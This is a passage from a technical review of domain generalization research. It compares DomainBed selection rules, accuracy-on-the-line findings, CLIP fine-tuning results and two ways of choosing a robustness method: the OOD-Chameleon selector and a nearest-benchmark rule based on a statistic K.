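Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no algorithm beat standard training by more than one point. That is true in the first and last columns, but CORAL led by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out. Under training-domain validation, CORAL led by 0.9 points on average, or 1.3 without the two digit datasets, where most algorithms scored about the same. CORAL had the highest average of the fourteen algorithms under each rule, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend either CORAL or standard training. Their results are better evidence that the choice of algorithm made little difference than that standard training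 was best.

Moving from the smaller ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 mattered more, raising the accuracy of standard training on those five datasets by 5.3 points, about four times CORAL's lead. The larger network also helps explain why standard training matched the best published results, averaging 81.9% on four datasets compared with 81.6% for the best competitor on each. Some of those competitors used ResNet-18, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard the comparison as refuting earlier work.

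Wang, Wu and Zhang argue in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* that domain generalization methods fail to beat standard training because there are too few training domains. They prove a hardness result about how many domains a method needs to reach low error in a new one. If they are right, data from another domain, such as a new hospital, would help more than a new algorithm. This is consistent with the large gains that Dong and colleagues measured from adding training domains.

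### Three rules for picking a model

Most robustness methods have a setting that controls how strongly they act. In IRM this setting is λ, and λ = 0 gives standard training, so "IRM" describes a family of models until someone specifies how to set λ. In domain generalization, researchers have no validation data from the test distribution, so any rule for setting λ relies on an assumption about how the deployment domain relates to the training domains. Choosing that assumption is the central difficulty of the field, which is why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call a method without a selection rule incomplete. Without the rule, readers also cannot tell whether the researchers tuned the method on the test data.

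Suppose the photographs of cows and camels come from four countries, and the fourth is the hidden test domain. In training-domain validation, we train models on 80% of the photographs from the first three countries and keep the model that does best on the remaining 20%. This makes sense if the photographs from the fourth country resemble those from the other three pooled together.

Leave-one-domain-out validation trains three models for each setting, each on two of the three training countries, and tests each model on the country left out. It then retrains on all three countries with the setting that had the best average result. This assumes that the three training countries and the fourth, the test country, are drawn from the same distribution of countries.

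Test-domain validation uses labelled photographs from the fourth country. DomainBed allows only one measurement per setting, at the end of training, to limit how much the search can exploit the test domain. Test-domain validation is still a form of oracle selection, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark methods.

The selection rule made a large difference on Colored MNIST. With test-domain validation, IRM reached 67.7% accuracy and standard training 57.8%. With training-domain validation, they scored 52.0% and 51.5%. The search had evidently produced better IRM models, but training-domain validation did not lead to their selection, because models that relied on colour scored well on that data. The near tie in DomainBed therefore partly reflects the selection rule. A method that can resist a spurious correlation has little practical value if its user cannot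 tell which setting to choose.

Attribute labels do not always make model selection reliable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) selected models by their average accuracy across groups on validation data. On one version of CelebA, a correction worked best on the test data when applied at position 6 in the network, but validation accuracy was highest at position 1, probably because small groups had very few validation examples. If a group has only two examples, a search over many models can find one that gets both right by chance.

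### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) found that OOD accuracy often rises with in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. If it did so reliably, picking models by ordinary validation accuracy would be enough. Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy.

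They plotted both accuracies on a probit scale, which applies Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The scale stretches the regions near 0% and 100%, where equal steps in accuracy become harder to gain. On many datasets, the points then lay close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + b

Suppose a = 1 and b = −0.5. A model with 90% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.28. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.78, which corresponds to 78% OOD accuracy. A model with 95% ID accuracy would reach 87% OOD accuracy, so a five-point gain in ID accuracy comes with a nine-point gain in OOD accuracy.

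The fit was very tight on some real shifts. R², the share of the variation that the line explains, was 0.996 for a newly collected ImageNet test set and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For camera traps in new locations, it was 0.881 among pretrained models but only 0.536 among models trained from scratch, which followed a different line. On several datasets, Miller and colleagues also varied model size, regularization, training time and the amount of training data. These changes moved models along the line but not off it.

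If all methods produced models on one tight line, any two models with equal ID accuracy would have about equal OOD accuracy, and the best policy would be to raise ID accuracy by the easiest means. A robustness method would be worth using for more than its effect on ID accuracy only if it lifted models above the line. Miller and colleagues left open whether such methods can do that, so their result supports standard training as the default but does not establish it.

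They also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Strong data augmentation reduced it considerably, so on this dataset a training choice made a large difference that ID accuracy would not reveal.

### When the two accuracies move in opposite directions

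In the cows and camels example, the background rule can have slightly higher ID accuracy than a shape-based model but far lower accuracy on the balanced test set. If we plot balanced-test accuracy against ID accuracy, the line through these two models slopes downwards.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this pattern in real data. They repeatedly retrained the last layer of each of ten networks already trained on Camelyon17, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The trend was clearer when they added classifiers trained to rely on different features from one another. OOD accuracy then rose with ID accuracy up to a point and fell after that.

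Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the pattern because those studies compared too narrow a range of models. When the team kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward slope disappeared. Varying the architecture may not help much, since different architectures often learn similar features.

The Camelyon17 evidence is limited because ID accuracy varied little among the standard models and the clearest slope came from a procedure designed to produce unusual classifiers. But Teney and colleagues also found inverse patterns on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, using ordinary methods such as standard training and class balancing. On Waterbirds, stopping training at the highest ID accuracy meant giving up OOD accuracy.

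Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that label noise combined with irrelevant features can also turn the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy negative. They proved a lower bound on OOD error for linear classifiers under these conditions.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) go further in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* and argue that accuracy on the line is a sign of an unsuitable benchmark. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears, so a benchmark that shows it cannot test robustness to spurious correlations. Most of the leading OOD datasets they audited show accuracy on the line.

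Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses X-rays of collapsed lungs to illustrate the problem. Many of the images included a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition, and a model learned to use it as a cue. Suppose a second hospital also takes many of its X-rays after treatment. The model would do well in a test there, but it could still miss the condition in untreated patients.

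The criticism applies to DomainBed. According to *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark built around spurious correlations, Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset that deliberately includes them. It is also the dataset where IRM gained ten points under oracle selection. DomainBed results are therefore good evidence about shifts to new styles and locations, but weak evidence about shifts that break a spurious correlation, such as cows appearing on sand.

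A defender of standard training could reply that most of these datasets come from real hospitals, cameras and websites, so if the line is common in them, harmful reversals may be rare in practice. Even where reversals occur, switching methods may not help much. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), specialised methods beat standard training significantly only when the researchers made a spurious correlation extreme. In that case, standard training did worse than chance, and the specialised methods still fell far short of a model that ignored the spurious feature.

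### Failures inside a good average

The argument that reversals are rare relies on accuracy averaged over a whole test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for parts of standard test sets where the line slopes downwards. Their method, OODSelect, starts by training hundreds or thousands of models on the same data and recording which OOD examples each one classifies correctly. It then searches for a subset s of a chosen size that minimizes

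corr(acc_ID, acc_OOD(s))

where each list contains one probit-scaled accuracy per model. A strongly negative result means that the models with better ID accuracy do worse on the subset.

For chest X-rays, the models were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (about 77%). The method found correlations of −0.3 or lower on roughly half of the CivilComments test set and a quarter of the TerraIncognita test set, but on only 6% of the PACS images.

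A search over so many possible subsets could find a negative correlation by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlation on models that had played no part in the search. For chest X-rays, it remained negative, though weaker, even when those models came from different architecture families. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the most frequently misclassified examples, so the subsets found by the search were not simply collections of hard images.

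It is less clear what the subsets have in common. The researchers describe the X-ray subset as clinically coherent, but "Pleural Other", one of the conditions they highlight, was present in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full test set. That difference is too small for a doctor to use to recognize the affected patients. Most of the other datasets had no suitable metadata, and AI-generated descriptions were inconsistent.

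Choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy is still the right policy for someone who cares only about average accuracy on the full X-ray test set, but not for a clinic whose patients resemble the subset. Rebalancing would not easily help that clinic either, because nobody has a label for the group that needs more weight.

### What pretraining already covers

DomainBed's networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains photographs much like some of the test images. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much this helps by comparing full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the last layer on top of the pretrained features. On the photographs in PACS, linear probing scored 97.7% and full fine-tuning 97.4%. On the sketches, which look much less like ImageNet, linear probing scored 45.9% and full fine-tuning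 77.1%. On OfficeHome, linear probing averaged 2.4 points higher than full fine-tuning.

Yu and colleagues consider pretraining with ImageNet's labels a leak of test information that makes comparisons between methods unfair. The ranking of algorithms changed when they used networks pretrained without those labels. But the leak is an advantage for someone deploying a model, who can legitimately use a network pretrained on images like those it will process in use.

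Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied a version of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. CLIP represents images and text as vectors in the same space. To measure how well the model aligned each test image in five DomainBed datasets with its correct label before any fine-tuning, they computed the cosine similarity between the two vectors. They removed images scoring below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.40, where the label often appeared as text in the image. They split the rest at 0.21, calling the higher-scoring images in-pretraining and the lower-scoring ones out-of-pretraining.

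They trained every method on the unsplit data and measured its accuracy on each part:

| | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining | All test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| MPA | 79.8% | 53.0% | 73.6% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| MIRO + MPA | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
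| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

Standard fine-tuning made CLIP six points worse, and CORAL, the best method in DomainBed, did no better. The methods that did help either limit how far training moves the model from its starting point or average its weights. MPA averages the weights over the course of training, MIRO keeps the internal features close to the pretrained ones, and CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones.

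These results support strong pretraining, but not plain fine-tuning afterward. CLIPood beat standard fine-tuning by 12.6 points, far more than any average gain in DomainBed. Some of that lead may come from hyperparameter choices, because Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended settings instead of giving every method an equal search. The settings recommended for standard training may suit CLIP poorly.

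The two parts differ in difficulty as well as in pretraining. Objects in poorly aligned images tend to be smaller, and even training on the test domain gave only 75.8% accuracy there. How far a method falls short of training on the test domain is therefore more informative than its raw accuracy. CLIPood fell short by 6.3 points on the in-pretraining part and 18.7 on the other. Much of this shortfall comes from TerraIncognita, and without that dataset it drops to 0.4 and 7.6 points.

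On the poorly aligned photographs in TerraIncognita, CLIP scored 4.5% without fine-tuning and 16.5% with standard fine-tuning, and the best combination of methods reached 24.9%. Training that included photographs from the test location reached 83.2%. Labelled photographs from the new location improved the score far more than any choice of method, which supports the default approach of putting effort into data.

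### Where the default holds and where it breaks

Newer foundation models have much the same weaknesses. In a master's thesis, Leinberger (2026) tested image models on synthetic pictures and found that the self-supervised models DINOv2 and DINOv3 held up much better than a supervised ResNet-50. The DINO models still failed on objects seen from above, and supervised fine-tuning often made their features unstable. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that models trained on both images and text also rely on shortcuts in medicine. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that neither scaling nor naive fine-tuning easily removes spurious features, because using them lowers the average loss that standard training minimizes.

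Standard training is a good choice when pretraining covers the kind of data found in deployment and the shortcuts in the training data still work there. The first condition is fairly easy to check with a few dozen labelled deployment examples, which would show whether a pretrained model's accuracy is close to CLIP's 97% on PACS or its 33% on TerraIncognita, and whether fine-tuning helps or hurts. If pretraining is strong, linear probing or a method that stays near the original weights is probably safer than full fine-tuning.

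The second condition is harder to check because ID accuracy can be high even when the condition fails. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* offers a partial test that needs no attribute labels. A trained model memorizes the exceptions to a shortcut one by one, so a fixed perturbation of the inputs flips its predictions on them far more often than its other predictions. In the Waterbirds experiment, the paper's method uses these flips to infer the groups. Rebalancing with the true groups gave 85.8% accuracy on the worst group, five points more than with the inferred groups and 28.5 more than standard training. The test works only if the training data contains some exceptions, such as a few cows on sand when most stand on grass.

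## The case for learning the choice from features of the dataset

Wiles and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell in advance, from the dataset alone, which robustness method will do best. Jiang and Teney treated the choice as a prediction problem. They ran five methods on hundreds of small datasets, recorded which ones did well on each, and trained a classifier called OOD-Chameleon to predict the good methods from a few measured properties of the data. Someone with a new dataset would compute the same properties and get a recommendation before training a model on it. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) proposed the simpler rule of using whichever method did best on the existing benchmark that most resembles the new dataset.

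### Building a dataset of datasets

Training a selector requires many datasets for which the best method is known. Jiang and Teney made theirs by resampling CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs annotated with 40 attributes. They took one attribute as the label and another as the spurious attribute, for example whether the mouth is slightly open and whether the person wears lipstick. They then set the strength of each shift by choosing how many photographs to draw from each of the four groups that the two attributes define. Four pairs of attributes, three training-set sizes (200, 500 and 1,000) and 60 combinations of shift strengths gave them 720 tasks. Half of the combinations contain one shift and half contain three. Every test set has equal numbers from all four groups.

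Each task gets a dataset descriptor, a short list of numbers that serves as the selector's input. Three of the numbers measure shift. For the cows and camels, let G₁ be the cows on grass, G₂ the camels on grass, G₃ the cows on sand and G₄ the camels on sand, out of n photographs:

- Spurious correlation: d_sc = (G₁ + G₄) / n = (570 + 330) / 1,000 = 0.90
- Label shift: d_ls = (G₁ + G₃) / n = (570 + 30) / 1,000 = 0.60
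- Covariate shift: d_cs = (G₁ + G₂) / n = (570 + 70) / 1,000 = 0.64

The strength of each shift is its distance from the balanced value of 0.5. Here the distances are 0.40, 0.10 and 0.14, so the spurious correlation is by far the strongest.

Together with n, these three numbers determine all four group sizes, so one can build a task with chosen values of the three. Adding the three equations and subtracting the total gives G₁ = n(d_sc + d_ls + d_cs − 1)/2, which is 1,000 × 1.14/2 = 570, and the other counts follow from the equations. Some combinations are impossible. If half the animals are cows and 90% of the photographs show grass, at least 40% of the photographs must be camels on grass, so the background cannot agree with the animal more than 60% of the time.

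The fourth number, r, is the availability of the spurious feature, meaning how easily a model can pick it up compared with the feature it ought to use. Jiang and Teney pass the training images through a pretrained network and measure distances between the resulting vectors:

r = Σ_y l_y / Σ_a l_a

Here l_y is the average distance from the images of class y to their centre, and l_a is the same average for the images with attribute value a. Suppose photographs lie on average 6 units from the centre of their animal class and 4 units from the centre of their background group. Then r = 12/8 = 1.5, which means the images cluster more tightly by background, so background is presumably the easier cue. Including r is a sensible response to the dSprites result of Wiles and colleagues, where swapping colour and shape changed the difficulty of the task but not the type of shift.

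The last two numbers are the training set size and the input dimension. The input dimension varied only in a separate set of 9,240 synthetic tasks, drawn from bell-shaped distributions.

Jiang and Teney then trained a model on every task with each of five methods: standard training, GroupDRO, oversampling, undersampling and logit adjustment. In most experiments the model was a linear classifier on top of a frozen pretrained network, which reduces the compute needed for thousands of training runs. They marked a method as suitable for a task if its worst-group error was within 0.05 of the lowest. If the five errors were 0.40, 0.31, 0.34, 0.28 and 0.36, the suitable methods would be GroupDRO and undersampling, and the task's target would be (0, 1, 0, 1, 0).

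The selector is a two-layer neural network with 100 hidden units. It learns to predict these five yes-or-no answers from the descriptor, and for a new task it recommends the method with the highest score. Jiang and Teney also tried predicting each method's error directly and choosing the lowest. On CelebA with linear classifiers, the version that predicted errors chose a suitable method in 53.6% of test tasks, compared with 75.0% for the version that predicted suitability. Rounding to yes or no probably helps by removing differences that are mostly noise. But when they fine-tuned the whole network on each task, predicting errors did better, at 73.6% compared with 67.8%. Varying the suitability threshold from 0 to 0.10 changed the worst-group error of the chosen methods by at most 0.6 points on CelebA with a ResNet18 network.

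This approach depends on what Jiang and Teney call the learnability conjecture. It holds that a selector can learn a mapping from measurable dataset characteristics to the suitability of algorithms, and can apply it to new shifts within its training range. The conjecture would fail if two datasets with the same descriptor often had different best methods, because no mapping could then be right about both. It would also fail in practice if covering the range took more tasks than anyone could feasibly run. Jiang and Teney offer no proof of the conjecture, and their evidence for it is the selector's performance on new tasks.

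### How much the selector gains

On CelebA tasks held out from the selector's training, with a ResNet18 network, the methods the selector chose had an average worst-group error of 47.7%. The best fixed method had 49.8%, and oracle selection, which always picks the best method for each task, had 44.9%. The selector therefore closed about 43% of the gap between the best fixed method and the oracle. Jiang and Teney also compare it with a "global best" method, chosen for its results over all the training tasks, which had an error of 51.3%. Measured from that baseline, the selector closed 56% of the gap. The best fixed method is the fairer baseline for someone deciding whether to use a selector at all, although nobody knows for certain beforehand which method that will be.

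An earlier version of the study, with 1,056 CelebA tasks, reports each fixed method's results on two networks. The table compares them with results from the later version's language experiments, which are averaged over two datasets (CivilComments and MultiNLI) and two ways of training the language model BERT. All figures are worst-group errors, and the random column for language is the mean of the five methods.

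| Tasks | Standard training | Random choice | Always undersampling | Selector | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet18 | 58.8% | 49.8% | 43.1% | 42.7% | 40.4% |
| CelebA, CLIP | 49.9% | 41.6% | 34.6% | 33.5% | 31.8% |
| Language, four set-ups | 62.7% | 55.4% | 48.9% | 47.9% | 45.8% |

Undersampling was the best fixed method in all of these set-ups. With ResNet18 the selector closed 15% of the remaining gap, with CLIP 39%, and on language about a third. A variant that learned from pairs of methods did somewhat better on CelebA, with errors of 42.0% and 33.0%, but the later version of the study uses the simpler design instead.

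The selector consistently beats a fixed choice by about a point. Switching from standard training to undersampling adds about 14 to 16 points, so one good method again brings most of the available gain. This is a reason for some caution about defaulting to standard training, at least for people who have group labels and care about the worst group.

In a harder test, Jiang and Teney trained the selector on CelebA and used it on MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the attribute is whether the photograph shows an indoor or outdoor scene. The methods the selector chose had worst-group errors of 39.0% with ResNet18 and 27.2% with CLIP. Jiang and Teney repeated the MetaShift experiment with the average error over groups as the target, and also tried coloured digits and OfficeHome, whose tasks pair two objects with two image styles.

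| Test tasks | Network | Random choice | Global best | Selector | Oracle selection | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift (average error over groups) | ResNet18 | 27.8% | 26.9% | 26.3% | 24.6% | 26% |
| MetaShift (average error over groups) | CLIP | 18.1% | 16.6% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 39% |
| Colored MNIST (worst group) | ResNet18 | 28.1% | 25.1% | 23.5% | 21.1% | 40% |
| Colored MNIST (worst group) | CLIP | 19.0% | 16.0% | 15.6% | 13.3% | 15% |
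| OfficeHome (worst group) | ResNet18 | 19.3% | 18.2% | 17.9% | 14.8% | 9% |
| OfficeHome (worst group) | CLIP | 15.1% | 14.4% | 13.5% | 11.4% | 30% |

The selector was ahead in all six rows, which is decent evidence that it learned something about imbalance in general and not only about faces. But the shares in the last column probably overstate its benefit, because they use the global best as the baseline, which can be a poor method. In the earlier CelebA experiments with CLIP, the global best had an error of 38.7%, compared with 34.6% for plain undersampling. The selector closed 75% of the gap when measured from the global best, but 39% when measured from undersampling.

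A selector trained only on tasks with up to 1,000 examples chose a suitable method in 81.7% of CelebA tasks with 2,000 examples and 80.4% of those with 3,000, using ResNet18, which is no worse than on the small tasks. A dataset of 3,000 examples is still small, but if the result holds for larger ones, one could use less compute by building the collection from small tasks and then applying the selector to larger datasets.

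### What the selector learned

Jiang and Teney compared the neural selector with a linear one and with a k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) rule, which looks up the most similar past tasks and copies their answers. In the earlier version of the study, the CelebA results were as follows:

| Selector | Suitable choice, ResNet18 | Worst-group error, ResNet18 | Suitable choice, CLIP | Worst-group error, CLIP |
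|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54.8% | 44.8% | 50.4% | 36.6% |
| k-NN | 62.9% | 43.5% | 65.3% | 34.8% |
| Neural network | 69.1% | 42.7% | 80.6% | 33.5% |

They infer that the relation between descriptors and methods is non-linear, and that the network does more than memorize past tasks. Both inferences seem right, but part of the non-linearity comes from how they encode the shifts. A d_sc of 0.1 is as strong a shift as 0.9, since both are 0.4 away from balance. A linear selector given the raw value cannot treat the two alike, and a nearest-neighbour rule places them far apart. Using the distance from 0.5 as the input might have narrowed the gap between these simpler selectors and the network. Both simpler selectors also did slightly worse than always undersampling, which needs no selector.

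The descriptor carries useful information. Replacing it with a simpler set of dataset properties from earlier work on choosing pretrained models raised the neural selector's error from 42.7% to 45.0% with ResNet18 and from 33.5% to 37.2% with CLIP. On the synthetic tasks, removing the input dimension, the availability r or the degree of spurious correlation hurt performance more than removing any other single number in the descriptor.

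To give people a rule they can read, Jiang and Teney also trained decision trees with at most three tests in a row. The tests that matter use the number of examples, the label shift and r with ResNet18 features, and the spurious correlation, the label shift and r with CLIP features. Trees trained to imitate the neural selector performed about as well. Jiang and Teney's conference slides show a simplified tree that only distinguishes mild from strong shifts and small from large datasets.

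On that coarse scale, the cows and camels dataset has a strong spurious correlation, a mild label shift and a mild covariate shift. With 1,000 photographs, it is as large as any vision task in the selector's training. The counts alone are not enough to reach a leaf in either of the two trees fitted directly to the CelebA results, because both trees also split on r, which depends on how the pretrained network represents the photographs. The background fills most of each picture, so r may well be high.

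In comparisons between pairs of methods, the choice between oversampling and undersampling depends most on the size of the dataset and the spurious correlation. Jiang and Teney connect this to earlier theory, which implies that undersampling works under more kinds of shift but does worse when the rare groups have too few examples. Undersampling leaves 120 photographs here, which is workable for a linear classifier on pretrained features, and it was the best fixed method across CelebA tasks that included training sets of only 200. Undersampling on frozen features is therefore the sensible recommendation. If the dataset had 200 photographs in the same proportions, only six would show cows on sand, and oversampling or GroupDRO would look safer. This is a judgement from the published comparisons, and the trained selector could choose a different method once it had r.

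### Benchmarks that disagree

Most practitioners will pick the method that did best on published benchmarks rather than build 720 tasks, so it matters whether benchmark results agree. Bell and colleagues took the worst-group accuracies published by Yang and colleagues and correlated them between each pair of datasets. Accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Results on Waterbirds and NICO++ conflicted, and DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second worst on NICO++. Results from WILDS, a collection of shifts from real applications, showed similar disagreement.

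Noise may explain part of this, because the worst group on NICO++ is probably tiny. Bell and colleagues point out that scores differ between methods about as much on NICO++ as on Waterbirds, with standard deviations of 5.8 and 6.2 points. So neither benchmark is too easy to separate the methods, but noise could still account for some of the spread.

Their explanation is that the benchmarks measure different things, and some do not measure resistance to spurious correlations. They propose three tests for a benchmark. Standard training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different worst-group accuracies, and the benchmark should agree most with benchmarks where the spurious correlation causes similar difficulty.

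ImageNetBG, which is supposed to test reliance on backgrounds, fails all three. Under standard training, its group accuracies have a standard deviation of only 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds. MultiNLI passes the first two but fails the third. Bell and colleagues do not fault MultiNLI for this, because its creators built it to test language understanding and others later adopted it to test for spurious correlations.

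### A statistic for how much the shortcut hurts

The third test needs a number for the difficulty that a spurious correlation causes. Bell and colleagues train two models on the same data, one with standard training (M_ERM) and one with a loss that gives rare groups more weight (M_RW). They then compare how well the two models explain the labels in the worst test group:

K = log [ P(Y_WG | X_WG, M_RW) / P(Y_WG | X_WG, M_ERM) ]

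Suppose the worst group consisted of a single photograph of a camel on grass. If the reweighted model gives "camel" a probability of 60% and the standard model gives it 20%, then K = log 3, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. A high K means penalizing the shortcut helps the worst group a lot, while a K near zero means the shortcut is not the main problem. On NICO++, K is −0.47, so the reweighted model fit the worst group worse than the standard one did.

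The obvious alternative to K is the mutual information between attribute and label, which Yang and colleagues used in a normalized form. It needs no trained model, but it does not measure whether a network can detect the attribute. Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds of Waterbirds images. The mutual information stayed the same because the recorded link between background and bird had not changed, but K fell because the network could no longer use the background so easily. When they added the noise to the birds instead, K rose. The availability r in OOD-Chameleon addresses the same problem with less computation than K, since it needs only the features of a pretrained network.

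K also seems stable. Replacing the reweighted model with GroupDRO gave values that correlated with the originals at 0.97, and the correlation stayed above 0.9 when the learning rate or batch size changed. Errors in the attribute labels are a bigger problem, because K becomes less sensitive to the spurious correlation as more labels are wrong.

### Copying the winner from the nearest benchmark

The resulting rule is to compute K for the new dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best on it. Bell and colleagues tested this rule by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. They compared it with always using GroupDRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and always using resampling, which had the best average over the valid ones. One of the eight datasets, Dollar Street, contains photographs of household objects from around the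 world, grouped by region. Another, Citybirds, is their version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| New dataset | Always GroupDRO | Always resampling | Nearest benchmark's best method | Nearest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% (CBLoss) | CheXpert |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% (reweighting) | Citybirds |
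| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% (LISA) | Waterbirds |
| Colored MNIST | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% (LISA) | Waterbirds |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% (LISA) | Colored MNIST |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% (resampling) | MetaShift |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% (reweighting) | Citybirds |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% (focal loss) | NICO++ |

The nearest-benchmark rule was best on four datasets and tied for best on a fifth. Bell and colleagues take this as evidence that choosing by similarity may improve performance. But the rule beat the better fixed policy by only 0.2 points on CelebA, 0.1 on Colored MNIST and 0.4 on Dollar Street. Its largest win, 1.1 points on Waterbirds, came from using the method that won on Citybirds, a near duplicate of Waterbirds that a real user would not have.

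On MetaShift the rule scored 7.7 points below resampling, the best method on that dataset. Averaged over the eight datasets, the rule reached 71.8%, compared with 72.3% for always resampling and 71.5% for always using GroupDRO. The averages used to select these fixed policies appear to have included the dataset under test, which would give the policies an unfair advantage. Even so, these results are no reason to prefer the rule to always resampling.

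The values of K explain the MetaShift failure. MetaShift has K = 0.18, and its nearest valid benchmark was Colored MNIST at 0.80. NICO++, at −0.47, was almost as far away on the other side. With so few valid benchmarks, even the nearest one may still be far away. A user could fall back on a fixed method when the distance is large, but the published rule doesn't include this step.

Citybirds is more worrying because it matches Waterbirds so closely, with the same K (1.32) and the same group sizes. LISA did best on Waterbirds, but on Citybirds it reached 88.5% while reweighting reached 90.5%. The two datasets differ only in their backgrounds, so either the ranking of the top methods is mostly noise or it depends on details that a single number does not capture. Either problem would limit any selector that aims for the single best method. OOD-Chameleon has a looser target, since it counts every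 method within 0.05 of the best as correct.

Computing K requires two trained models, so the rule is not algorithm selection in the strict sense, and anyone who has already trained a reweighted model has a decent candidate. K also requires labelled examples of the worst group, which its definition takes from the test set. Held-out training data could replace these if the groups stay the same in use, but holding out a fifth of the cows and camels data yields only six cows on sand, too few for a reliable estimate. K values from different networks are not comparable, so CivilComments, the only valid text benchmark, had no neighbour and was left out of the test.

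### Imbalance in training is not the coming shift

OOD-Chameleon's descriptors are easier to compute, but they come entirely from the training data and are easy to misread as measures of the shift. They equal "degrees of shift" only because every test set in the study is balanced, so any imbalance in training is also a difference from the test set. For the cows and camels, d_sc is 0.90 and the recommendation is the same whether the next country has cows on sand, the same mix as before, or a background that nobody has photographed.

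Jiang and Teney reply that worst-group error does not depend on how common each group is in the test data, so a user can try to reduce it knowing only the training imbalance. This holds as long as each group looks the same in the test data as in training. The selector's task is therefore narrower than its name suggests, since it only predicts which of five methods best handles an imbalance already visible in the training data. None of the listed descriptors records whether the user expects deployment data to resemble the training data. If the two are similar, the background rule may do better.

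The reply does not cover attribute values that never occur in training, such as a new hospital or a cow on snow, which do not show up in the group counts. Yang and colleagues also found that rebalancing does not help with such values, and apart from standard training, every method OOD-Chameleon chooses from either rebalances the data or gives more weight to groups that are rare or on which the model performs poorly. The methods that did well on unseen values in the comparison by Wiles and colleagues, pretraining and augmentation, are not among its options. Jiang and Teney say that adding methods is straightforward, and the code is easy to extend, but each added method requires another training run on every task, and they leave open whether the selector stays accurate when the candidates are more alike.

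The selector also requires attribute labels. Jiang and Teney replace them by clustering the images of each class by their pretrained features and treating the clusters as attribute values. On CelebA, the selector then chose a suitable method in 73.2% of tasks with ResNet18 (75.0% with true attributes) and 72.0% with CLIP (78.5% with true attributes). On MetaShift, using clusters instead of true attributes raised accuracy from 80.6% to 83.4% with ResNet18 and lowered it from 76.7% to 72.6% with CLIP. The losses are modest, and the approach is far more usable without the need for attribute labels. But these figures only measure how well the selector chooses a method. GroupDRO and group resampling also need groups, and running them on guessed groups has a separate drawback, as in the Waterbirds experiment of *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*.

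The descriptors as defined also cover only two classes and two attribute values. To use OfficeHome, which has 65 classes and four styles, the study drew two of each at a time. With more classes, the share of examples whose label and attribute agree no longer describes the table of counts, so someone would have to design a new descriptor and train a new selector on it. Jiang and Teney suggest learning the descriptor from the data instead of designing it by hand.

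Later work suggests that a dataset's distance from balance is an imperfect measure of the trouble it will cause. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) studies which mix of groups gives the most robust model and finds several optimal mixes, some of them far from balanced. It derives a direction for changing the mix that can work better than moving towards balance. The cows and camels example is close to a pure spurious correlation, for which the analysis adds no useful guidance beyond balancing. For mixed shifts, though, the best policy may be a skewed sample that none of OOD-Chameleon's five methods is designed to produce.

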